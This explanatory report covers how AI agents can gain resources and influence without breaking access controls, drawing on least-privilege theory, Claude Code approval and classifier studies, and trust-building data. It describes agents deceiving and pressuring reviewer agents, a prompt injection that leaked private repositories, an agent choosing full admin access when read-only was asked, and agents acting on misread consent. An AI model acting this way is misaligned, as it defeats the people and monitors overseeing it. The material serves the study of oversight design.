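# How AI agents can gain resources and influence without breaching their access controls

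## What permissions and spending caps limit, and what they do not

An AI agent is a language model that works towards an objective by choosing for itself which tool to use next, such as a web browser, a code repository or a payment system. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, reconcile accounts and buy supplies. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its limits. Most operators rely on access scoping, which limits the agent to named systems, data and actions through its credentials, the digital keys that other systems check before they respond. Many add a spending cap, which limits the money or computing the agent may use in a given period, and an approval step for actions with larger consequences.

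Permissions and spending caps limit what an agent can do directly. But agents also write messages, give advice, file requests and exchange work with other agents, and the people and programs that receive these can act on them with their own permissions. An agent can therefore gain money, access or influence even when no credential is compromised and every access check works as intended. How much it can gain this way depends on how others respond to it, which the access settings don't show.

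### How operators limit an agent

Access control usually starts with identity. In security guidance of July 2026, Microsoft advises operators to give each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written purpose, instead of a shared password. Otherwise, an investigator may find out which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call. The operator then assigns the identity roles, preferably each limited to a single task, and scopes that set which workspaces the agent may enter, which data it may see there, and whether it may read, write, export or administer.

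Much of what an agent is permitted to do depends on its access token, a string that its software presents with each request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. If the user connects it with an older type of token that covers all repositories, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. If the user only wants a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools, and a newer, fine-grained token can restrict it to those tools in that repository. But if the next task is to fix a failing build, the assistant will need permission to write code.

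Operators can also set finer limits than which tools an agent may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the call contains (recipient, file path, amount), how much data comes back, and what access a sub-agent receives. A limit on a single payment can be enforced by checking the contents of the call, but a daily spending cap also requires a running total kept outside the agent. *Right to History* (2026) attaches a budget to each authorisation. An agent that delegates work can pass on no more than what remains of its own budget, so it cannot turn $500 into two budgets of $500. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes combining these limits in one grant that names the resource, the operation, the bounds on value, the expiry date, whether the agent may pass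 the grant on, and the approval it needs.

An instruction to stay away from the production database may shape an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't enforce anything, and text that the agent reads later can override it. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a design published by the network company Cloudflare, therefore puts enforcement in the network and in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. The agent gets a credential for a single task, such as reading three named tables in the next ten minutes, and the credential expires with the task. The design reserves human approval for a few decisions, mainly creating or changing a task's template and some high-risk actions, because people become less attentive when they must approve many similar requests, a problem known as approval fatigue.

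### Least privilege

These arrangements follow the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, held that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone asks how a misuse happened. Neither reason requires an assumption about what the program, or the agent, is trying to do.

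Actual systems fall far short of the rule. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. In tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases. Microsoft describes how teams come to grant agents too much access. A team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants something broader than the fix requires because redesigning the role takes time. An agent with access to email, files, tickets and code can also combine what it finds in all of them, even though each connection may look harmless on its own.

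Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that a list of current privileges does not show everything a user could eventually access. To find out whether a user could ever read a file, they wrote, one must check whether the user has access now, whether the user can change the file's access settings, whether the user can change who may change those settings, and so on. They still concentrated on direct access, and called this perhaps the chief defect of their approach because they saw no conceptual reason to treat indirect access differently.

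### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through permitted dealings with other programs. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates this with a password file and two programs called Alice and Bob. Bob has no permission to write to the file, but it may talk to Alice, which may write to the file and writes whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. The access settings show that Bob may talk to Alice and that Alice may write to the file, but they don't show that Alice writes what Bob asks. If Alice stops doing so, Bob loses its authority without any change to the settings.

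Careful, well-meant arrangements can also produce such indirect access. Miller and Shapiro consider a security officer who asks for a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. Suppose that Alice, as a precaution, has let Bob use the object only through a small intermediary program that she can switch off. Bob may use the object every day and still not appear on the officer's list.

Miller orders the possible answers to "what can Bob reach?" by size:

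CP ⊆ EP ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

CP stands for Bob's current permissions and EP for the permissions he will eventually hold. CP is trivial to compute but, in Miller's word, unsafe, because a check against it can miss an indirect path. EA is Bob's eventual authority, which nobody can compute in general because it depends on what programs will do. TA is a crude upper bound on that authority, based only on the map of who may contact whom. It is easy to compute and safe, but an operator who relied on it would forbid many harmless arrangements, because it assumes that everyone who could help Bob will. BA, a less crude upper bound that takes account of how some of the parties behave, is therefore the useful measure.

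For programs, BA is within reach, since an analyst can read the code of the intermediary. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of these notions for a small programming language. A manager has no code to read. An operator who wants a realistic bound on an agent that deals with people has to find out how those people in fact respond, which is an empirical matter. (Parkinson and colleagues use the term "effective authority" for something narrower, namely what an agent can make the deployed system do directly or through the credentials and tool servers in its reach. A manager who would sign if asked does not enter into that count.)

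### A purchasing agent with a $500 cap

Suppose a company lets an agent spend $500 a day on supplies. The agent may also send messages to a manager, who can sign for $50,000. On a given day it asks for the full $50,000, and the manager agrees with probability p. Its expected reach that day, the average amount of money that can move because of what it does, is

expected reach = $500 + p × $50,000

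At p = 0.1, expected reach is $5,500, eleven times the cap, although no credential has changed. At p = 0.01, it is $1,000, still double the cap. If the company halves the cap to $250, expected reach at p = 0.1 falls only to $5,250. If it instead halves p by giving the manager better information or more time, expected reach falls to $3,000. If it instead added a second signatory who independently agrees one time in ten, expected reach would fall to $1,000.

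In Miller's terms, the agent's current permission is $500 and the bound from the map of contacts is $50,500. A behavioural bound lies between the two. It would be $2,500 if the payment system rejected every agent-initiated order above $2,000, whoever had signed it. The expected figure of $5,500 is an average, not one of Miller's bounds, which contain no probabilities. On any single day the agent can move either $500 or $50,500.

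The formula also leaves out factors that mostly favour the agent. It assumes a single request, but an agent could ask on ten different days. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one grant would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They probably aren't independent, since a manager who has refused once may grow suspicious or get tired of refusing. The chance of approval, p, also changes with the amount requested. A $5,000 request with a 90% chance of approval adds $4,500 on average, nearly as much as the $5,000 expected from a 10% chance at $50,000.

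Reach does not measure harm. The company may need the supplies, and the manager may be right to sign. The sum is the same whether the agent serves the company well, has misread the stock figures, or is following instructions that a fraudulent supplier planted in an invoice.

### Four routes that leave credentials intact

The manager's signature is one example of a larger class. An agent can get past its own permissions, without breaking any, by four routes:

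- Requests for more access. The agent asks an approver, the person or program that accepts or refuses its request, for a new permission, a higher cap or a single exceptional action. Operators may also raise an agent's standing limits after a good record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks where an agent's reputation score is above a threshold.
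- Persuasion. The agent changes what someone believes or wants, and that person then uses permissions of their own. The purchasing agent might convince the manager that prices are about to rise.
- Advice that people act on. A buyer asks the agent which supplier is best and follows the answer. The agent has requested nothing and perhaps argued for nothing, yet its output settles where the money goes.
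- Coordination among agents. Ten purchasing agents with caps of $500 can place $5,000 of orders with one supplier in a day, unless the operator has set an aggregate limit, a limit on what the group may use or do in total.

The routes overlap, since a request with a misleading reason is also an attempt at persuasion. Security staff would call it social engineering if it deceives or presses someone into granting access. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they need different remedies. An operator can redesign an approval form, but that has no effect when a buyer asks an agent for a recommendation, because the buyer doesn't use the form.

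Security theorists have formalised coordination further than the other routes. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, maps a company's agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or the two can communicate, provided that the distance between their permissions in the company's systems exceeds a threshold the security team has chosen. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The map can reveal cases that a permission-by-permission review may miss, such as an agent that cannot open a sensitive database but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel notes that an arrow marks exposure and does not show that any influence took place, and offers the method as a complement to access control. The map includes only agents, however, so the manager in the purchasing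 example would not appear on it.

An agent that uses a stolen password, or exploits a bug to skip a check, has breached the access controls, and the remedies are new keys, patches and better isolation. Miller's definition of authority also excludes such breaches, since Bob has authority only if he and Alice rely on the system's overt rules.

Parkinson and colleagues recount a report in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent did not need a stolen password because its token already covered the private repositories. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack. This is a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a party without credentials tricks a program that has them. The roles are reversed when an agent gains resources or influence by request or persuasion,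 because the person holds the credentials and the agent supplies the text.

### The case for scoping

The best argument for access scoping is that it limits direct damage even if the agent behaves badly or is cleverer than its operator. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that no agent can misuse a credential the operator never issued, because that credential does not exist in the system, and that this should remain true as agents grow more capable. This seems right, and few other safeguards have the same advantage. A monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning may fail against a better reasoner, while withholding a permission fails only if somebody supplies it or the enforcement breaks.

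Silverlock gives the example of a finance agent that collects a settlement report from a payment processor each night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. The agent can also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the agent until the tools and the network have closed the paths to the processor and its support desk. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, and the harness blocks it. The summary cannot carry the data out either, because its format allows only a status and totals, and it goes to one fixed channel. The example illustrates the design but does not test it, and Silverlock says the design would not stop a leak through a compromised approved destination, an overly permissive output format, or a path outside the checks.

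To do anything its permissions don't cover, a well-scoped agent has to go through another party, who can refuse. Parkinson and colleagues propose automating part of that refusal. In their proposal, an agent starts with a small set of permissions, and each temporary addition uses units from a budget that refills over time. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administering 9, and repeated requests use more. The number of units also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent already has one of these three and by 3 if it has two, and no number of units is enough for the third. When the budget runs out, the system sends the owner a single combined request, so a person still makes the final decision. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well this would work in practice.

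If the company had given the purchasing agent the manager's signing power outright, the agent would control $50,500 in spending. Keeping the manager's power to refuse requests lowers the expected amount by 89% if the manager approves one request in ten, and by about 10% if the manager approves nine in ten.

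## How people answer an AI agent's permission requests: the Claude Code data

In the purchasing example, the manager's chance of approving a request was a made-up number. The AI company Anthropic has measured something close to it for Claude Code, its agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before it runs a command or changes a file and asks the developer for permission. The developer is the approver, like the manager, and may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

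Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people answer an AI agent's permission requests. The article appeared in August to announce and explain Anthropic's decision to stop asking people to approve most of the agent's actions. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later releases start in auto mode on every plan.

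### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the displayed text had changed.

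Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a sampling error of about two percentage points in either direction. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. Someone who has accepted fifty harmless prompts has learned that they don't need reading. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, or how many testers saw it late. Testers who click quickly probably get through more prompts, so part of the fall may have occurred because quick clickers made up more of the group still answering after fifty prompts.

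Anthropic also compared the two approvers command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

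If a company had required both the classifier and a person to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands would have gone through, compared with 116 with the classifier alone. That is a small benefit for keeping a person at every prompt. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, but would have refused about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The same things seem to have made commands look acceptable to both. In the purchasing example, the second signatory cut expected reach so sharply because that signatory's answer did not depend on the manager's.

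### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a developer who refused every dangerous prompt, and 2% of the harmless ones for other reasons, would approve 97.0% overall. A developer who refused the same share of harmless prompts but only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 97.9%. The overall rate hardly distinguishes the two, so Anthropic needed an experiment with planted commands.

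The comparison with plans is more informative because it suggests that users will push back when asked differently. A plan typically comes before the work and describes the intended steps in ordinary language, so the developer can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt is one of many that appear during the work, and it shows a command whose effects the developer has to infer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do (a few reports fell under both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

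Refusing a command also holds up work already under way, whereas a developer who rejects a plan loses little and can ask for a better one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that tools distinguish refusal of a single action from refusal of a whole approach, and that designers stop treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

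However, part of the gap could arise because a plan contains many steps, and one bad step is enough to reject it. If developers objected to each step independently 3% of the time, the rate at which they refuse prompts, they would reject a sixteen-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if they reviewed it no more carefully than a prompt. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. So the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people would catch.

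*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that attention differs by type of request, because it asked the same people about reviewing code and approving actions. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk was evidently not enough to change the habit. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers in general, but the results fit Anthropic's figures. Many developers review the code closely but approve the steps that produce it without close review, although a step can delete data or expose a password without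 leaving any trace in the finished code.

An agent often gains access through such a step. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the action because of the mismatch. In a permission prompt, the two roles might differ by only a few characters in a long command. An operator could require agents to list every new permission in the plan in plain terms, such as "can read the bills" or "controls the account", though Anthropic's data do not show how many people would then refuse.

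### The setting of the test, and who published it

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, and an employee had stated the conclusion in advance. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, recalls asking Claude Code staff about safety at a conference the month before. One replied that evaluations would follow in the coming weeks and that, for the main categories of risk, the dangers were "far lower than the average human reviewer". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Anthropic chose the commands and the comparison. The article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

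The testers were also paid to do coding tasks in a test environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own work, and some may have approved it for that reason. A developer who could lose a week of work has more reason to read the prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, but this effect seems likely to be smaller. So 13.6% is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, by an unknown amount. The fall over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, since they were equally low at the start and at the end.

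An independent experiment found a very different refusal rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was 79% when the assistant proposed posting publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% when it proposed calling the airport to confirm a flight.

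Several differences could account for the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data. There were only 18 of them, compared with more than 50 in Anthropic's longer sessions. More than a third of Yan's prompts called for refusal, compared with a single prompt in Anthropic's test, and people who often find something wrong have a reason to keep looking. An operator can't assume that either figure applies elsewhere, because an approver's refusal rate depends on how readable the request is, how many came before it and how often refusal has turned out to be right.

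Most real permission prompts are harmless, so a low refusal rate does less damage than the experiment alone might suggest, but it is also harder to correct. Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model judged how severe the harm in each session was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the order of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

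This comparison uses real work with real stakes, but users chose their own approval mode. Developers who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier and would therefore lead to more harm under any approver. And because the sample contains only flagged sessions, the percentages are not rates for Claude Code as a whole. A separate test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence about the classifier's effect because the models rarely gave way even without an approver. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models with no approver.

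### Requests for personal data

An agent may also need information. To book a domestic flight, it will ask for a name and date of birth, and perhaps for a passport number, which the booking does not require. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants chose the data they thought it needed for various tasks. They also answered 20 questions about sharing data, in which they could always allow access to an item, allow it once, refuse it once or always refuse it.

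Five of the 20 questions included data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect the wrong data, and participants had first answered questions about their privacy concerns, which tends to make people more cautious. Even so, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once, and only 3% never shared unnecessary data.

Participants' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the task needed an item. They refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5% of the time when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they had wrongly thought it necessary. They were more guarded with obviously sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases, sometimes blocking tasks that needed it. With an obscure but harmless-sounding item, such as a workspace name, they shared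 too much in 88.9% of cases.

Fatigue probably does not explain this, since the whole study took about 18 minutes. Participants seem not to have known enough to say no. Someone who does not know what a booking service requires will tend to accept the assistant's account of it. Slower or less frequent prompts would not tell that person what is required, but a prompt that marked an item as optional might. Participants gave up no real data, and the researchers decided which items were necessary, so the results may not show how people would choose in practice.

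Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a program to answer such requests on the user's behalf. It used each person's earlier answers and those of similar people to predict their decisions, and was correct 85.1% of the time. Approving every request would have been correct 69.3% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were approvals. The program approved 15.2% of the requests that people would have permanently refused. Its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time, but covered only about a quarter of requests.

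A predictor of this kind is designed to reproduce the answers the user would have given. If a user tends to share too much, out of habit or ignorance, the predictor will treat that tendency as a preference and repeat it. It saves the user from answering and may be more consistent, but it does not independently assess whether a request is justified.

### A program as approver

Anthropic's classifier instead checks actions against rules and the user's request. Most routine actions never reach it. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, on the grounds that reading changes nothing and developers can review and undo edits. The classifier reviews other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, in two stages. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a second pass uses more reasoning to recheck whatever the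 first flagged.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It withholds the agent's explanations because it feared that they could persuade the classifier to approve an action. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved something, which could be false even if the agent was not trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tools, since a web page or file could contain planted instructions. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a test set of real mistakes when it could read the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

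A drawback of this design is that if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. A human approver could scroll up and check, but would also read the agent's account of why the action was fine.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when a reviewing agent does listen to the agent seeking approval. In three of their simulated settings, one agent sought approval for a data-protection proposal, a piece of code or a research report, and a second agent reviewed the request against a written policy. Every request had a flaw that gave grounds for rejection. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

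Instructing agents to deceive raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 19 points for persuasion and 6 for coercion. The coercion figure is low partly because some agents declined to threaten anyone. In runs where the agent attempted coercion and otherwise followed its instructions, approvals rose by 15 points, though Smith and colleagues think this overstates the effect. When reviewers refused after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and generally judged the case on its merits. They were much worse at catching falsehoods. Agents told only to persuade, and forbidden to invent facts, still made false claims in 57% of runs, compared with 3.5% of runs without the instruction.

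The averages combine results that varied widely with the setting and the two models involved. In some cases an instruction to persuade had a large effect, and in others the researchers could detect none. No model was the most persuasive everywhere. Smith and colleagues let runs with an influence instruction continue after a refusal but ended comparison runs at the reviewer's first decision, so some of the increase came from asking again. The agents were also told to influence the reviewer, so the experiment shows what they could do, not how often they would do it unprompted.

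This kind of argument can't sway Anthropic's classifier, because the classifier never receives it. Smith and colleagues did not test a reviewer shielded in this way, so it is uncertain how much the precaution helps. Their results suggest it is sensible, particularly since the reviewers they tested resisted open threats but were misled by plain statements of fact.

### Misread consent

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also assembled a set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted while trying to help. The classifier let about nine of these (17%) through, but because the set is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

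In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. When one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the next one. Anthropic reports that it tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

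Agents can make the same mistake about their own users. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had been told earlier in the day not to proceed with some new software. That evening, it brought the software up again as the solution to the day's technical problems. Its user replied with a word that, in their conversations, meant roughly "go on". The agent took this as approval, and it announced the installation and began it in the same turn. It had stolen no credential and had not been refused that evening, and its behavior can be explained as a misreading of a vague reply, without assuming a worse motive.

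The 17% is higher than the 11% that the classifier missed in the test with paid testers, probably because a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than a helpful action that goes slightly too far. No group of people has judged the same 52 actions, so the 17% can't be compared with a human miss rate. The set also isn't neutral, since some actions are in it only because an employee refused them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It repeats that advice in the August article for changes to production systems.

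Outside tests have found both better and worse results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites another external test, AmPermBench, in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of excessive actions. In that test, 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope, probably because Anthropic lets file edits inside the project through unchecked. Yan notes that AmPermBench used deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic's own analysis also found that most misses involved ambiguity, though its miss rate was far lower.

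In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue from cases like these that people cannot be removed from the approval process. Whether "fix this bug" includes permission to change a shared database depends on what the user meant, and if the user never said, even a perfect model cannot find out. They add that a language model used as a judge can itself be manipulated. They also note that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 commercial agent systems they examined asked people to approve actions as they came up, and none relied on a model alone to infer what the user intended.

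The appeal to industry practice is weaker now that Claude Code has changed its default. The argument about missing information still holds, and it explains why a better classifier may not bring the misses close to zero. But it shows only that users have the relevant knowledge, and people often fail to use what they know, as Anthropic's testers did. Wang and colleagues accept this. They describe current approval prompts as badly designed and favour systems in which a program filters out the clear cases and leaves a few hard ones to a person.

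Auto mode already does some of this. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent may also ask the user directly when the classifier has stopped it. A person who sees one such request in an afternoon should give it more attention than someone on their fiftieth prompt. Yan's experiment offers some evidence on whether that is enough. A second group of participants saw only the ten actions that a model had chosen to escalate, which included all seven excessive ones. They approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who answered all 18 prompts.

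## How limits are raised as an agent builds a good record

People who are tired of answering an agent's requests for approval can arrange not to receive them. Claude Code lets its users approve whole classes of actions in advance, and an operator can widen an agent's standing limits at any time. The agent doesn't have to ask for the change, because if it works well for long enough, somebody may decide the checks aren't worth the trouble.

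### Approvals and interruptions over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

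Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters.

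That is plausible for programming, where people can test the work and undo most of it. But an interruption usually comes after the action has begun, which is too late if the action was sending an email. The interruptions also seem to have been mostly about the quality and pace of the work. In 32% of cases the user wanted to correct Claude or supply technical context, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who watches for those things learns more about how well the agent programs than about what it would do with access to the payroll.

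The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much any one person's trust grew. Anthropic published the figures five months after the earliest of these users signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and may have been keener on automation from the start. Anthropic also says that some people were just changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

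Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence that people supervise less as results improve. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users because they work for the company that makes the product.

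The longest stretches of unsupervised work grew too. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes at the start of October 2025, and by January 2026 the equivalent figure was over 45 minutes, though the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across releases of new models. Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole explanation, since they would have produced jumps, and it suggests growing trust as one of several others. If trust did contribute, users were extending to each new model the trust that its predecessor had earned. (The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.)

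### Standing permissions

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run certain shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and a program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can, so Anthropic treats such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing everything. Nearly everyone who had written a rule had therefore let the agent run almost any command without asking.

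Few of them probably meant to. A developer who is asked to approve the same Python script ten times in a morning will want to stop the prompts, and a rule allowing all Python commands does that. But the rule stays in the settings file after the script is finished, and it applies to the next project and the next model. In the terms used earlier, the agent's permission has grown as well as its authority.

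Users also loosen limits themselves, outside any written rules. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

These settings don't show how much the agent's record influenced the decision, because people tired of prompts would write the same rules. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing the checks altogether. An engineer like that may relax the limits on an agent with a mediocre record, as long as nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

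Companies also loosen approval centrally. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and stopped relying on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave their code for engineers to review in the morning. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar mode, and the company reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all. These are the vendors' own accounts, and in each case a program now checks the actions that a person used to approve.

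It is much harder to find well-documented cases of a company raising an agent's spending cap because of its record. The same pressures probably apply, since a low cap leads to repeated requests just as a narrow permission does, and staff who depend on the agent may lobby for a larger budget.

### What 500 completed tasks can show

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent wants to raise the agent's $500 cap. The company starts out 95% confident that the agent is trustworthy, meaning it would handle a much larger budget as well as it handles the present one. An agent can be untrustworthy in this sense without having bad intentions. For example, it might order stationery well but misread the terms of a large contract. The agent has now completed 500 tasks without a failure.

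How much this should reassure the company depends on how an untrustworthy agent would have done on the same tasks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds after the record = odds before × (success rate if trustworthy ÷ success rate if untrustworthy)⁵⁰⁰

The starting odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If both kinds of agent succeed 99% of the time, the fraction is 1, and it is still 1 when raised to the 500th power, so the company's confidence should stay at 95%. If the untrustworthy kind succeeds only 97% of the time, the fraction is about 1.02. Over 500 tasks, that multiplies the odds by about 27,000, to roughly 500,000 to 1, and the company should be almost certain that the agent is trustworthy.

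The figure of 27,000 also depends on the record being perfect, which should be rare. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would get through 500 tasks without a failure only about once in 150 attempts. A more typical record would contain five failures, and each failure is three times as likely to come from the untrustworthy kind:

| Failures in 500 tasks | Success rate if untrustworthy | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the agent is trustworthy |
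|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 97% | 27,000 | 99.9998% |
| 5 | 97% | 100 | 99.95% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.37 | 88% |

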